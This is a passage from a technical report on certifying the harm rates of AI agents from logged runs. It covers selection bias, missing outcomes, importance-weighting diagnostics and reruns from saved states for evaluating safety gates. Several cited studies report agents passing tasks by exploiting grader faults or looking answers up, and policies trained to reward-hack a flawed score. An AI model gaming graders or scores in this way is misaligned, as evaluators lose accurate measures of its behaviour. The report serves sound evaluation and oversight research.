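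In a harm log, the natural default is "no harm", so the same fault would make an agent look safer. If a random half of the runs went ungraded and the log stored them as harmless, the new agent's estimated harm rate would fall from 3.9% to about 2%. Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the graded fraction. A certificate should also state it, and the log needs a separate value for "unknown".

Developers also remove runs deliberately. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace data errors to their causes, describes a pool of training trajectories that contains only runs with the correct outcome. Such a pool may suit training, but anyone who later used it as a log would not see the failures. Training systems that filter responses by reward, or defer long ones to a later batch, also make the sample depend on the outcome. Li and colleagues recommend forming batches without regard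 to outcomes. Dropping whole tasks can cause bias too. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns about analyses that exclude tasks that all other models solve or that none of them solve.

Anyone who has to remove runs should record the reason for each removal. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports cutting 345,667 collected trajectories to 213,796 and logging a reason for every exclusion. Most of the reasons don't matter for certifying a single agent, such as the exclusion of 63,485 trajectories from models outside the study. But it might matter that the study dropped 18,294 runs that had a result but no trajectory, and 43,001 that had too few events or steps. In a harm log, very short runs could include crashes and runs that a gate stopped immediately.

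### Harm that appears after the log ends

Some harm takes time to surface. A security flaw in committed code may go unnoticed for months, and a user may not need a deleted file until the end of the quarter. If $F(t)$ is the share of eventual harm that has surfaced $t$ days after a run, the harm rate measured from a log whose runs are all $t$ days old is $h\,F(t)$. If the runs differ in age, $F(t)$ is replaced by its average over the runs. Suppose a developer collects runs at a steady rate for 90 days, and harm is equally likely to surface on any of the 90 days after a run. On the last day of collection, only half of the harm has surfaced, so the new agent's estimated harm rate is 2% instead of 3.9%.

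The remedy is to put a time limit in the definition of harm, such as "within 90 days of the run", and to use only runs at least that old. This age rule has to apply to harmful and harmless runs alike, because adding younger runs as soon as they turn out harmful would bias the estimate upward.

This conflicts with short retention periods. If harm surfaces on day 60 and the transcript expired on day 30, the developer knows that harm occurred but may not know which action caused it or how likely that action was. Storing each run's importance weight before its transcript expires solves the problem, but only for target policies that exist by then.

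### Which redactions are harmless

A redaction doesn't affect the estimate if the analyst can still compute each run's contribution to it. For the weighted harm rate, that contribution is the weight times the harm label, so the text can be redacted once the log contains both.

| Removed material | When removing it is harmless |
|---|---|
| Names, passwords and file contents | After someone has labelled the harm and the log holds both agents' probabilities |
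| Reasoning | Under the same conditions, if the weight already accounts for the reasoning |
| The time at which harm occurred | If the certificate covers only complete runs, with no new gate that might stop them earlier |
| Whole transcripts | If the choice of which to remove was random, or if their weights and harm labels remain |

Zhao and colleagues tested a reduced record on 300 runs of a command-line agent. The record kept only scores, the harm and cost of each step, and the final outcome. For a gate that stops runs, they certified the same harm ceiling from this record as from the full one. Without the harm of each step, the lowest ceiling they could certify rose from 0.064 to 0.159.

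The order of the work matters because labelling the harm usually requires the full transcript. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of agent logs and compared their findings with reports from several safety organisations. Pass-or-fail scores concealed actions such as refunds and charges of more than double the correct amount. An agent that makes a syntax error can get the same failing score on a task as one that deletes an entire code branch. In other cases, the agent passed by looking up the answer online or exploiting a fault in the grader.

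A developer who kept only task scores and deleted the transcripts would therefore permanently lose the harm labels. Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging the grader's input, rubric and decision along with the agent's inputs and actions. For rare events, such as a deleted database, they advise designing the search to miss as few cases as possible, since people can easily check the few candidates it finds.

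Even a transcript that looks complete needs checking. The airline benchmark's grader replays the correct actions through the same software that records the agent's, so the grader's actions can end up in the agent's transcript. Liu found them in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, but the record contained the complete correct sequence. An analyst using these records would compute probabilities for actions the agent never took. Replaying old records to label harm can also go wrong. When Liu regraded four files from a related benchmark, the software rebuilt the simulation without the user's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program still printed them as ordinary results.

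### Counting every run that started

The easiest safeguard is to count all runs started, including crashed attempts that the harness retried. A component that the agent cannot alter should record each run before the agent acts. Reviewers can then work out how many runs are missing and limit how much those runs could skew the results, even without knowing what happened in them.

Suppose 10,000 runs started, 200 are missing, and about 155 of the remaining 9,800 (1.58%) were harmful. If none of the missing runs was harmful, the old agent's rate is 155 in 10,000, or 1.55%. If all 200 were harmful, it is 355 in 10,000, or 3.55%. Collecting more runs would not narrow this range if the same share were missing.

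For a new agent, the first section's method of weighting the harmless runs gives the upper end of the range. If $n$ is the number of runs started, the upper estimate is

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{kept runs}} W_i\,(1 - Y_i).$$

The formula again counts as harm everything that the kept harmless runs don't account for, which now includes the missing runs. With 2% of runs missing at random, it gives 5.8%, so the new agent fails a 5% ceiling that it actually meets. If the log has lost half of the harmful runs and nothing else, the formula gives exactly 3.9%, because it never uses the harmful runs. The estimate still needs a margin for sampling error. It is useless if someone has deliberately discarded most of the harmless runs, since it gives 90% when only a tenth of them are kept.

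### Weighting by the chance of being kept

If the chance that the log keeps a given run is $r$, dividing that run's contribution by $r$ corrects the selection:

$$E\!\left[\frac{K\,W\,Y}{r}\right] = E[WY],$$

where $K$ is 1 for a kept run and 0 otherwise. The average is again over all runs started. This requires knowing $r$, which must be above zero for every kind of run that matters.

The simplest way to know $r$ is to set it. Suppose the developer keeps every flagged transcript and a random tenth of the others, and weights those others ten times as heavily. The estimate is then correct on average even if the classifier is poor, because a transcript's chance of being kept depends only on its flag. A poor classifier does make the estimate less precise. With the classifier described above, which misses a fifth of harmful runs, the standard error for the new agent rises from 0.4 to about 0.7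 percentage points, and the largest weight rises from 5 to 50.

OpenAI's rules for the Decisions API come close to this design. They let the company keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated safety review. Before using such an archive, an analyst would need to know whether the sample was random and what share of requests it covered.

A developer can also choose some runs at random before they start and exempt them from every later filter. The developer doesn't need to know how the filters behave, but the exemption must hold even when a run crashes or someone requests its deletion. If a tenth of the 10,000 runs are exempt, the developer can estimate the old agent's harm rate from 1,000 complete records, but the estimate for the new agent would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The exempt runs could also show how often the filters would have removed harmful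 transcripts, but only about 16 exempt runs would be harmful, too few for a precise estimate.

### Outcomes missing because of what they were

If nobody controlled the selection, its probabilities have to be estimated. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, study runs whose records stop partway and never resume. They call the loss ignorable if, given the recorded history, it is unrelated to the next outcome and state, and nonignorable otherwise. The data alone can't show which kind it is. Their baseline method models the expected reward in each situation using only the surviving records. They prove that this method converges on the right answer if the loss is ignorable but can be biased if it isn't.

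Their correction weights each surviving record by one over its estimated chance of survival. An ordinary classifier can't learn this chance because it depends on the outcome, which is unknown for the lost records. They therefore use a shadow variable, which is related to the outcome but unrelated to whether the record survives once the outcome, situation and action are known. The method chooses survival probabilities so that the weighted surviving records match the full set on quantities known for both, including the shadow variable.

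Wang and colleagues assume a correctly specified model of how records go missing, a chance of survival above some fixed positive minimum for every record, and a valid shadow variable. In a simulation that met these assumptions, records with high rewards were more likely to disappear. Without the correction, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 90% of trials with 500 runs and 82% with 1,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. With the correction, the intervals contained the true value in 93% to 98% of trials.

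They also artificially removed data from 4,490 complete records of sepsis patients. The estimated value of the doctors' own treatment policy was 1.08 with all the data, 0.50 with only the remaining data, and 0.99 when the method corrected for the missing data. The method's confidence intervals rely on a normal approximation. It also can't handle situations described by many variables, so an analyst would first have to summarise an agent's context in a few numbers.

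Finding a shadow variable can be hard. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) uses the next recorded state as one, which suits logs that have lost some outcomes but still contain what happened afterwards. The method requires every outcome to have some chance of being recorded and some chance of being lost. The next state must be unrelated to whether the outcome was recorded, given the current state, action and outcome. It must also differ enough between outcomes to tell them apart.

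For example, suppose half of the harm reports are missing from the running example, but the log still shows whether the user later asked to restore a file. In the runs with known outcomes, users did so after 80% of harmful runs and 5% of harmless ones. Requests followed 6.185% of all runs. The harm rate is therefore

$$\frac{0.06185 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 1.58\%,$$

compared with 0.8% among the runs with known outcomes. But when harm is rare, this calculation is fragile. If the true rate of requests after harmless runs were 5.5% instead of 5%, the answer would be 0.9%.

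## Measuring whether the log covers the risky actions

Even a log that holds every run that started, complete and correctly labelled, can contain too few of the actions that matter for the certificate. The coverage condition requires only that each action the new agent may take had a positive chance of appearing. A command with a one-in-a-million chance meets this condition but will probably never appear in 10,000 runs. A developer therefore also needs to know how much evidence the log holds about each risky action.

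### Impossible actions and actions that did not appear

Suppose the 10,000 runs in the running example contain no destructive command. The old agent may have been unable to issue one because a permission list or a top-p filter ruled it out, which is a structural gap in coverage. Or it may have been able to issue one but by chance never did, which is a sampling gap. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) treats a structural gap as a failure of identification, which more data cannot fix, and a sampling gap as a failure of estimation.

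If the command was possible, its absence from 10,000 runs shows with 95% confidence only that its probability was below about 0.03%. The new agent issues it in 10% of runs, so any logged instance would have a weight of at least 333 (0.10/0.0003). Collecting 200 instances, as many as in the original example, would take at least 670,000 runs.

If the command was impossible, the new agent's harm rate is somewhere between 0.9% and 10.9%, the two figures from the first section, and a longer log would not narrow that range.

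The same data can fit both explanations. In an example from Zivich and colleagues, all 15 people in one group received a treatment. Perhaps nobody in that group can go without it, or perhaps 1% do. In the second case, 86% of samples of 15 would still contain no untreated person, so only outside knowledge can settle which explanation is right.

An agent's developer often has that knowledge, because they can inspect its tool permissions, forbidden tokens and sampling filters. Structural gaps are likely to be common. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025), which presents a method for logs with such gaps, points out that logging policies often include hard eligibility rules or safety constraints. A gate that always blocks deletions is one such constraint.

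When the analyst estimates propensities from the log, the statistical model's settings can create or conceal a gap in coverage. Zivich and colleagues fitted a random forest to their example. Every action had a positive estimated probability when each final group had to contain at least ten people, but with a minimum of five, the estimate for the missing action could fall to zero, which makes its weight infinite.

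### Coverage diagnostics on the running example

With 200 deletions in the log, the usual diagnostics look like this.

| Diagnostic | How to compute it | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | $(\sum W)^2 / \sum W^2$ | about 7,500 |
| Largest weight | Maximum of $W$ | 5 |
| Share of the estimate from the top runs | Weighted harm in the 1% of runs that contribute most, divided by the total | 86% |
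| Harmful events behind the estimate | Count, split by action | 158, of which 60 followed a deletion |
| New agent's probability on rare actions | Sum of $\pi$ over actions with $\mu$ below a limit, here 5% | 10% |

Most of the estimated harm comes from the 60 harmful deletions, and all of the log's evidence about deletions comes from 200 runs, even though the log looks good in the first two rows.

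The effective sample size misses this because it uses only the weights and ignores which runs ended in harm. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that the formula rests on so many assumptions that it is hardly a reasonable approximation. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) defines the quantity the formula is supposed to approximate by comparing the error of the weighted estimate with the error from sampling the target directly. In the running example, about 2,400 runs of the new agent would give the same precision as the log, so the figure of 7,500 is about three times too high for this question.

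*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes two alternative formulas that also use only the weights. The inverse of the largest normalized weight gives 2,000 here, and perplexity, which is based on entropy, gives 9,200.

The effective sample size can even improve as coverage disappears. In every row of the next table, the new agent deletes in 10% of runs, and only the old agent's behaviour varies.

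| Old agent's chance of deleting | Expected deletions in 10,000 runs | Weight on each | Effective sample size | Standard error of the harm estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 5 | 7,500 | 0.4 points |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 925 | 1.7 points |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1,000 | 100 with one deletion, 10,000 with none | 5.5 points |
| 0 | 0 | None | 10,000 | More runs do not help |

In the third row, 37% of logs would contain no deletion. In those logs all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is at its maximum, and the estimate is a reassuring 0.9% with a narrow margin of error.

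The average weight does reveal the missing coverage in this case, because it is 0.9 instead of 1. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, define the support divergence as the new policy's total probability on actions that the old policy could never take. With correct propensities, the average weight tends to one minus this number. They also prove that the weighted estimate is too low by exactly what those actions contribute to the expected outcome, here 10% × 30% = 3 percentage points. Some analysts divide the estimate by the average weight to reduce noise. They should record the average first, because the division hides the shortfall.

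A better check uses the two agents' probabilities rather than the actions that happened to appear. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, use the term "audit blind spots" for regions that the new agent visits often and the log covers poorly. Their measure of mismatch, applied to a single decision, is

$$\Psi = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\mu(a)} = \frac{0.10^2}{0.02} + \frac{0.90^2}{0.98} = 0.50 + 0.83 = 1.33.$$

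Dividing 10,000 by 1.33 gives the effective sample size of 7,500 again, but the separate terms are more informative. Deletions are a tenth of the new agent's behaviour but contribute more than a third of the 1.33. Their term also grows without limit as the old agent's probability of deleting approaches zero, whether or not the log contains a deletion.

The number of logged deletions also limits the precision of any weighted estimate. Let $\alpha$ be the new agent's probability of a risky kind of behaviour, $\beta$ the old agent's, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the outcome within it. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, show that the standard error is at least

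$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}.$$

For deletions, this is 0.46 × 0.10/√200, or 0.32 percentage points, which is most of the estimate's 0.4-point standard error. Only more logged deletions, not adjustments to the weights, can lower this floor.

### Why careful agents, rich contexts and long runs make coverage worse

Safety training reduces the evidence about the actions it discourages. If training cut the old agent's deletion rate from 2% to 0.02%, 10,000 runs would contain about two deletions instead of 200, and recording 200 would take about a million runs. A well-trained agent is also most careful where mistakes do the most damage, as in the earlier example of scratch and production systems, so its log has the least data on the actions and situations that matter most for a harm certificate.

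The amount of context also affects coverage. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studies strict overlap, which many estimators require. For a choice between two actions, strict overlap means that each action's probability stays above a fixed minimum $\eta$ in every situation. If $\eta$ is 10%, nobody can predict the action from the context with more than 90% accuracy, even with unlimited context.

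When the two actions are equally common overall, strict overlap also limits how much the contexts before one action can differ from the contexts before the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them can be at most

$$(1-2\eta)\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta},$$

which is 1.76 for $\eta$ = 10%. If each independent fact in the context adds 0.1 to the divergence, 18 facts already exceed the limit. The size of the log does not enter the formula. A language-model agent reads thousands of tokens and is supposed to act on them, so strict overlap is a lot to ask.

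Leaving facts out of the analysis improves overlap but can bring back hidden confounding. In the same example, taking the system prompt into account raised the largest weight from 5 to 50. D'Amour and colleagues describe a way to avoid this tradeoff. If the context influences the choice only through a short summary, such as whether a backup exists, overlap on the summary is enough.

Coverage can fail over long runs even when no single action is rare. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proves this for an agent in a corridor with two hidden lanes. At each step, the agent can continue or pass through a gate that puts it in a known lane. The old agent takes every action with a probability of at least one in six. The new agent always continues, so its result depends on which lane its first step leads to. Passing through a gate erases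 the information about which lane that was, so a logged run is useful only if the old agent never passed through one.

With 24 steps, that is one run in 22,000. To identify the new agent's value with 90% reliability, an analyst needs 43 logged runs for 4 steps, 1,110 for 12 and 143,982 for 24. No estimator can do this with fewer logged runs, even one given full descriptions of both candidate environments. Seven runs of the new agent would be enough.

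Jajoo designed this as a worst case, but something similar could happen with a coding agent. Suppose the old agent has a one-in-three chance of making a backup at each step, and a backup makes every later deletion harmless. To judge a new agent that never makes backups, the analyst needs runs in which the old agent made none. Only about three in 10,000 runs would reach 20 steps without a backup.

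### Evidence from language models

A small study from 2026, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, compared estimates from logs with the results of running each new policy. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct played Wordle, in which the player has six guesses to find a hidden word. Only 156 words were allowed, so every action probability could be computed exactly. The log held 2,000 games. In 15% of guesses, the logging policy picked a word at random, so every valid word had at least about a 0.1% chance of being picked on each guess.

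Some of the new policies were reward hackers, meaning they raised a flawed score while playing worse by the intended measure. The flawed score gave more credit for a correct letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place. Seven attempts to produce a hacker by reinforcement learning failed, so the study trained the hackers to imitate a scripted player. The study's preset rule was to trust an estimate only if its effective sample size was above 5% of the games.

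| New policy | Effective share of games | Largest weight | Guesses near the old policy's minimum probability | Estimated flawed score | Actual flawed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar player | 0.64 | 7 | 5% | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 |
| Worse player | 0.12 | 42 | 12% | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Better player | 0.03 | 169 | 1% | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Mild hacker | 0.00 | 2,041 | 16% | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Hacker that solves more games | 0.00 | 64 | 15% | 0.507 | 0.524 |
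| Hacker that rarely solves a game | 0.00 | 223 | 15% | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The estimates were accurate to about 0.01 where the effective sample size passed the threshold. The effective sample size was 0.00 for all three hackers tested, even though every word had a positive chance of appearing in the log. If a hacker is almost certain to choose a word that the old policy picks 0.1% of the time, that guess has a weight of about 1,000, and two such guesses in one game have a combined weight of about a million. If 15% of guesses were of this kind, more than half of five-guess games would contain at least one.

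A low effective sample size doesn't identify a hacker, since the better player also failed the threshold. It also doesn't prove that an estimate is wrong, since two of the failing estimates matched the actual score to three decimals. But an analyst with only the log could not have distinguished those two from the one that was off by 0.12.

The largest weight was an even poorer guide. Another policy also had an effective share of 0.00, although its largest weight was only 15, compared with 29 for a policy whose estimate was accurate. Almost all its weights must have been tiny. From these figures, their average must have been below 0.08 instead of 1.

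The results come from one small model, one random seed and one flawed score, so other agents that exploit a flawed score might stay closer to the old policy. The log would cover a harmful agent well if that agent favoured actions the old policy often took.

Landesberg and Narayan's experiment with chatbots shows that smoothing the weights can raise the effective sample size without fixing poor coverage. Five configurations answered 4,961 prompts, and Llama 3.3 70B served as the logging policy. For a larger model, a changed system prompt and a deliberately unhelpful configuration, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log. Smoothing raised it to between 82% and 95%, but the weighted estimates still ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, no better than chance.

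This is partly because smoothing did not add any answers of the kind the new configurations write. To measure this, Landesberg and Narayan found the range of average token probabilities that contains 90% of a new configuration's own answers. Only 19–49% of the logged answers fell within that range, and Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on logged data when the share is below 70%. The propensities were also faulty. An exact copy of the logging policy should have had an effective sample size near 100%, but the raw figure was 26%.

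The 70% rule is unsuitable for rare harm. In the running example, safe choices make up 90% of the new agent's behaviour and 98% of the log, so the log would pass easily even if it contained no deletions.

With agents that act over many steps, the new model soon reaches situations that the log does not contain. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how soon by switching between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B in the middle of coding tasks. Gonuguntla stopped each recorded run at 30% or 70% of its length, rebuilt its state in a fresh container and let either the other model or the original one continue. The runs continued by the original model served as controls, since numerical noise can make these diverge too. The study comprised about 900 runs of up to 50 steps each.

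| Switch | Logged steps still valid after a switch | Same, in the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Small to large model, early | 3% | 27% |
| Small to large model, late | 34% | 63% |
| Large to small model, early | 8% | 74% |
| Large to small model, late | 39% | 86% |

After an early switch, about three quarters of the runs diverged at the next action. The comparison used exact command strings, so harmless differences in wording counted as divergence. Grouping commands by their effect may keep more of the log usable. However, the models ran at temperature zero, so apart from numerical noise the log contained no alternative actions to weight.

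Gonuguntla also tested the common shortcut of predicting the result of a switch from the second model's own logged run on the same task. The predictions matched the actual outcomes 97–100% of the time, but only because almost every run failed. The shortcut missed all three successes that followed a switch and predicted two that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have made three errors instead of five.

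These models were weak, solving at most 3% of the tasks, and there were only five cases. But a harm certificate faces the same imbalance, so a method that predicts "no harm" for every run of the old agent would be right 98.4% of the time.

### What clipping, narrower claims and fitted models give up

Clipping caps large weights, which the first section showed is unsafe for harmful runs. In the running example, capping weights at 2 raises the effective sample size from 7,500 to 9,700 but lowers the estimated harm rate from 3.9% to 2.1%. Even the empirical Bernstein limit is then only about 2.8%, well below the true rate. The estimate becomes more precise because clipping gives less weight to the deletions, which are the reason for the certificate. Clipping also cannot fix a structural gap, because an action that never occurred has no weight to clip. An analyst who clips should report in the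 certificate the diagnostics from before clipping.

A log that doesn't cover every risky action can still support a certificate limited to the situations it does cover. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the old agent never deleted anything on production systems. The new agent's harm rate on scratch systems is 3.9%, and the log supports that estimate, but the true rate across scratch and production systems is 7.4%. The log can therefore support a certificate for scratch systems, which is useful only if the harness keeps the new agent away from production.

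Sachdeva and colleagues also consider removing every uncovered action from the new policy and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. If deletions were impossible for the old agent, the modified agent would never delete and would cause harm in 1% of runs. The certificate would cover this modified agent, which may be less useful. The harness would also have to check whether the old agent could have taken each proposed action, and after several upgrades this could mean running a series of old models.

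The alternative they found particularly effective is to limit how often the new policy may take uncovered actions. For example, if every run with a deletion counts as harmful and the other runs have a 1% harm rate, an agent can delete in up to 4% of runs and stay within a 5% harm ceiling, before any allowance for sampling error.

Such limits weaken over long runs. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose several treatments in imitation of doctors and a second model choose among them. With four proposals, no treatment can become more than four times as likely as in a single proposal. Over ten decisions, though, the factor could reach 4 to the tenth power, about a million. Pei and colleagues also note that imitating doctors does not guarantee that the log covers every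 treatment the system selects.

Another option is to limit the claim to a shorter part of the interaction. The health-coaching study described earlier, *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, evaluates one turn at a time and does not claim an unbiased estimate of a whole conversation's value. This avoids multiplying many ratios, but it leaves out harm caused by an early action that leads the agent into a worse situation.

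Fitted outcome models predict the harm after each action, including actions missing from the log. If the log has only safe choices and 1% of those runs end in harm, a simple model might predict 1% for deletions too. The new agent's estimated rate would then be 1% instead of 3.9%. Doubly robust methods, which add importance weights to the model, do not correct this because the log has no deletions to check the predictions against.

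Agreement between evaluation methods may not reveal poor coverage either. Pei and colleagues report that their system outperformed an estimate of the doctors' policy according to both a doubly robust estimate and fitted Q evaluation. Fitted Q evaluation learns from the log to predict each treatment's long-term outcome. Both methods rely on a fitted outcome model, so they could share an error about treatments that doctors rarely gave.

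Tamano's method avoids some coverage gaps by computing the weights from an earlier point in the record. For example, before an agent finds out that it is on a production system, it may still have a positive chance of deleting something later, so the weights can be computed. But the method also needs an outcome model whose error is the same on production and scratch systems, and the developer can't check this without a logged deletion in production.

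Liu and colleagues' simulated environment also has to extrapolate when the new agent takes an action that isn't in the log. A developer who uses any fitted model can at least state how much the result depends on that model. For example, if the old agent never deleted anything, the new agent stays within the 5% ceiling only if fewer than 41% of its deletions cause harm, and the log contains no evidence about that percentage.

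## Getting evidence about dangerous actions the log lacks

No method described so far can show what happens after an action missing from the log. If the old agent never deleted anything in production, someone has to run a production deletion, or a close imitation of one, and see what damage it does. A developer can do this on live systems, in copies of logged situations, in purpose-built tests or in a simulator trained on the log.

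| Source of evidence | Main cost | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration in deployment | Real harm | Future use resembles the period of exploration |
| Reruns from saved states | Saving the states in advance, then computing time | The restored copy responds as the live system would |
| Fresh sandbox tests | Building realistic tasks | The agent and its surroundings behave as they do in deployment, and the tasks are a fair sample |
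| Simulator learned from the log | Training the simulator | Its predictions are right for actions and situations missing from the log |

### What exploration in deployment costs

Exploration means deliberately making an agent take actions that it would otherwise seldom take. Suppose the developer in the running example raises the old agent's rate of destructive commands from 2% to 5% for 10,000 live runs, by having the harness overrule the model in about 3% of them. The log then contains 500 deletions instead of 200. Each extra deletion replaces a safe choice, so the number of extra harms is

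$$10{,}000 \times (0.05 - 0.02) \times (0.30 - 0.01) = 87.$$

The total rises from 158 to 245. But each deletion now has a weight of 2 instead of 5, provided the harness records 5% as the propensity. The standard error of the new agent's harm rate falls from 0.40 to 0.26 percentage points, and the empirical Bernstein limit falls from 5.4% to 4.8%. The limit is now below the 5% ceiling, so the agent passes.

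Exploration is hard to justify when less harmful ways of getting evidence are available. Another 6,500 ordinary runs would also bring the limit below 5%, and any harm in them would have happened anyway. Running the new agent live about 1,150 times would certify it about half the time under the exact binomial bound, and would cause about 27 extra harms. Exploration is more useful when the old agent takes the action so rarely that ordinary runs have no realistic chance of providing enough data, or when one log has to be used to evaluate many future agents.

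The developer has to decide how much harm from exploration is acceptable, then work out how precise an estimate that allows. In the example, choosing the exploration rate for precision alone would mean having the old agent delete in about 38% of runs, which would cause about 1,040 extra harms.

Small random exploration is defensible when the developer would tolerate any of the possible actions in ordinary use. For example, an agent might choose at random between moving a file to a trash folder and archiving it, or between two ways of asking the user for confirmation. The harness should be able to undo the result, the developer should decide in advance how many harms will end the experiment, and the people whose systems are involved should have agreed to it. Deleting production data at random does not meet these conditions, however useful the resulting evidence would be.

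Exploring only tolerable actions limits the evidence it can provide. In the earlier example with backups, harm followed 10% of the deletions with a backup and 90% of those without. Making the 300 added deletions only in directories with a backup would cause 27 extra harms instead of 87, but it would give no evidence about deletions in directories without one.

Very rare exploration gives little evidence even about the actions it includes. If the harness picks at random among five tolerable commands in 1% of runs, each command is guaranteed only a 0.2% chance of being chosen. If the new agent uses one of these commands in 10% of runs, that command's weight could be as high as 50, and collecting 200 examples of it could take 100,000 runs.

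### Reruns from saved states

A developer who saves the state of the system before a risky step can later restore a copy and try the action there. This works even if the old agent could never have taken that action. Suppose the old agent in the running example never deleted anything, and 100 of its 10,000 safe choices led to harm. The developer picks 400 logged situations at random, restores a copy of each, runs the destructive command in every copy, and finds harm in 120.

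To keep the total chance of error at 5%, the analyst allows 2.5% for each of the two upper limits. The exact limits are about 1.2% for harm after a safe choice and 35% for harm after a deletion. Since the new agent deletes in 10% of runs, its certified harm rate is at most 0.90 × 1.2% + 0.10 × 35%, or 4.6%. The agent passes without any user having lost a file. If the new agent's probability of deleting varies by situation, the developer should sample situations in proportion to that probability.

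The result depends on whether the copies respond as the live systems would. AGENT-RISK, the framework by Zhao and colleagues, includes a direct test of this. Their experiments concern changes to gates, for which they sort the logged runs into three groups:

- If the new gate would have made the same decision at every step, the logged outcome stands.
- If the new gate would have ended the run, the harm before that point stands, and the developer declares what happens afterwards.
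- If the new gate would have refused an action and let the agent try again, the log doesn't show the rest of the run.

The new harm rate is the total harm in the three groups divided by the number of runs. Only the last group needs reruns.

In the main experiment, an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B worked on command-line tasks for up to 15 steps. Harm meant executing a call that broke a stated rule, such as the ban on network access or the ban on changing files outside two folders. A smaller model scored each proposed call for risk but blocked nothing. The log contained 7,200 runs. Zhao and colleagues considered two gates that would refuse high-scoring calls and allow up to two retries. The looser gate would have refused at least one call in 14% of the runs, and the stricter gate in 41%.

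The stricter gate would have changed nothing in 4,271 of the 7,200 runs, and 387 of those were harmful. In another 92, it would first have refused a call at the last step, when the agent had no chance to retry, and 23 of these runs were already harmful. The remaining 2,837 runs had unknown endings. If all had ended in harm, the overall harm rate would have been 0.451. If the agent had always given up after a refusal, only harm from before the refusal would have counted, and the rate would have been 0.100. Zhao and colleagues restored the saved states for these 2,837 runs, refused the call and let the agent continue. They found harm in 730, which gives an overall rate of (387 + 23 + 730)/7,200, or 0.158.

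They fixed these predictions before reading the results of live runs with each gate. The table also shows three shortcuts that need no reruns.

| Method | Harm with the looser gate | Harm with the stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.100 to 0.451 |
| Log plus reruns | 0.279 | 0.158 |
| Live runs | 0.288 | 0.165 |
| Treat every refusal as the end of the run | 0.043 too low | 0.065 too low |
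| Ignore the gate | 0.057 too high | 0.179 too high |
| Cut the refused calls from the log | 0.023 too high | 0.025 too high |

The decision rule, also fixed in advance, was to approve a gate if the 95% upper limit on harm was at most 0.25 and the 95% lower limit on task success was at least 0.37. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. With the reruns added, the rule approved the stricter gate and rejected the looser one, as it did on the live runs. Treating every refusal as the end of the run and ignoring sampling error would have made both decisions wrong.

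The reruns needed 15% as many calls to the agent as the two live trials, and about half as many as a smaller live test that would usually have reached the same decisions. Including the calls used to produce the log, the total was about two thirds of that for the live trials. The harness also had to save states before anyone had chosen a gate. It made 16,456 snapshots, which took 3.1 seconds each on average and 441 gigabytes of storage. A gate with a fixed threshold can first refuse a call only at a step that scores higher than every earlier step, so saving only the states at those steps would have reduced the storage to 173 gigabytes.

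#### How good the copies have to be

In all four comparisons of this kind, live harm was higher than the reruns predicted, by 0.001 to 0.008. The other two comparisons used a smaller command-line agent (0.029 predicted, 0.030 live) and an airline booking agent (0.4975 predicted, 0.4983 live). Every difference was within the margin that Zhao and colleagues had set in advance. But underestimating harm makes an agent look safer than it is, so a certificate should allow for this error.

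Zhao and colleagues show how much error in the copy is tolerable. Let $m$ be the share of runs that the log leaves open, $\zeta$ the gap between the true harm rate and the ceiling, and $\gamma$ the largest difference between the copy and the live system in the probability of any outcome. If $m\gamma \geq \zeta$, the resulting error in the harm rate could be as large as the gap, and no number of reruns can support a reliable certificate. In the running example, the new agent's deletions are the open 10% of runs, and its harm rate is 1.1 percentage points below the ceiling. The probability that a deletion causes harm in the copy must therefore differ from the true probability by less than 11 percentage points.

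If the copies are good enough, a decision may need surprisingly few reruns. Let $p$ be the harm rate in the open runs and $\bar p = p + \zeta/m - \gamma$ the rate that would just reach the ceiling, less the allowance for error. A test that wrongly approves with probability at most $\alpha$ and wrongly withholds approval with probability at most $\beta$ needs on average at least

$$\frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\ \alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(p,\ \bar p)}$$

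reruns, where kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes with the given probabilities. With the stricter gate's harm ceiling, perfect copies, $\alpha$ = 5% and $\beta$ = 10%, this comes to about 21 reruns. The corresponding minimum for live runs is about 96. The calculation treats the rest of the log as exactly known and ignores the requirement on task success, so a real test would need more. Even so, a random sample of the open runs can be enough for a decision.

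#### What the method assumes

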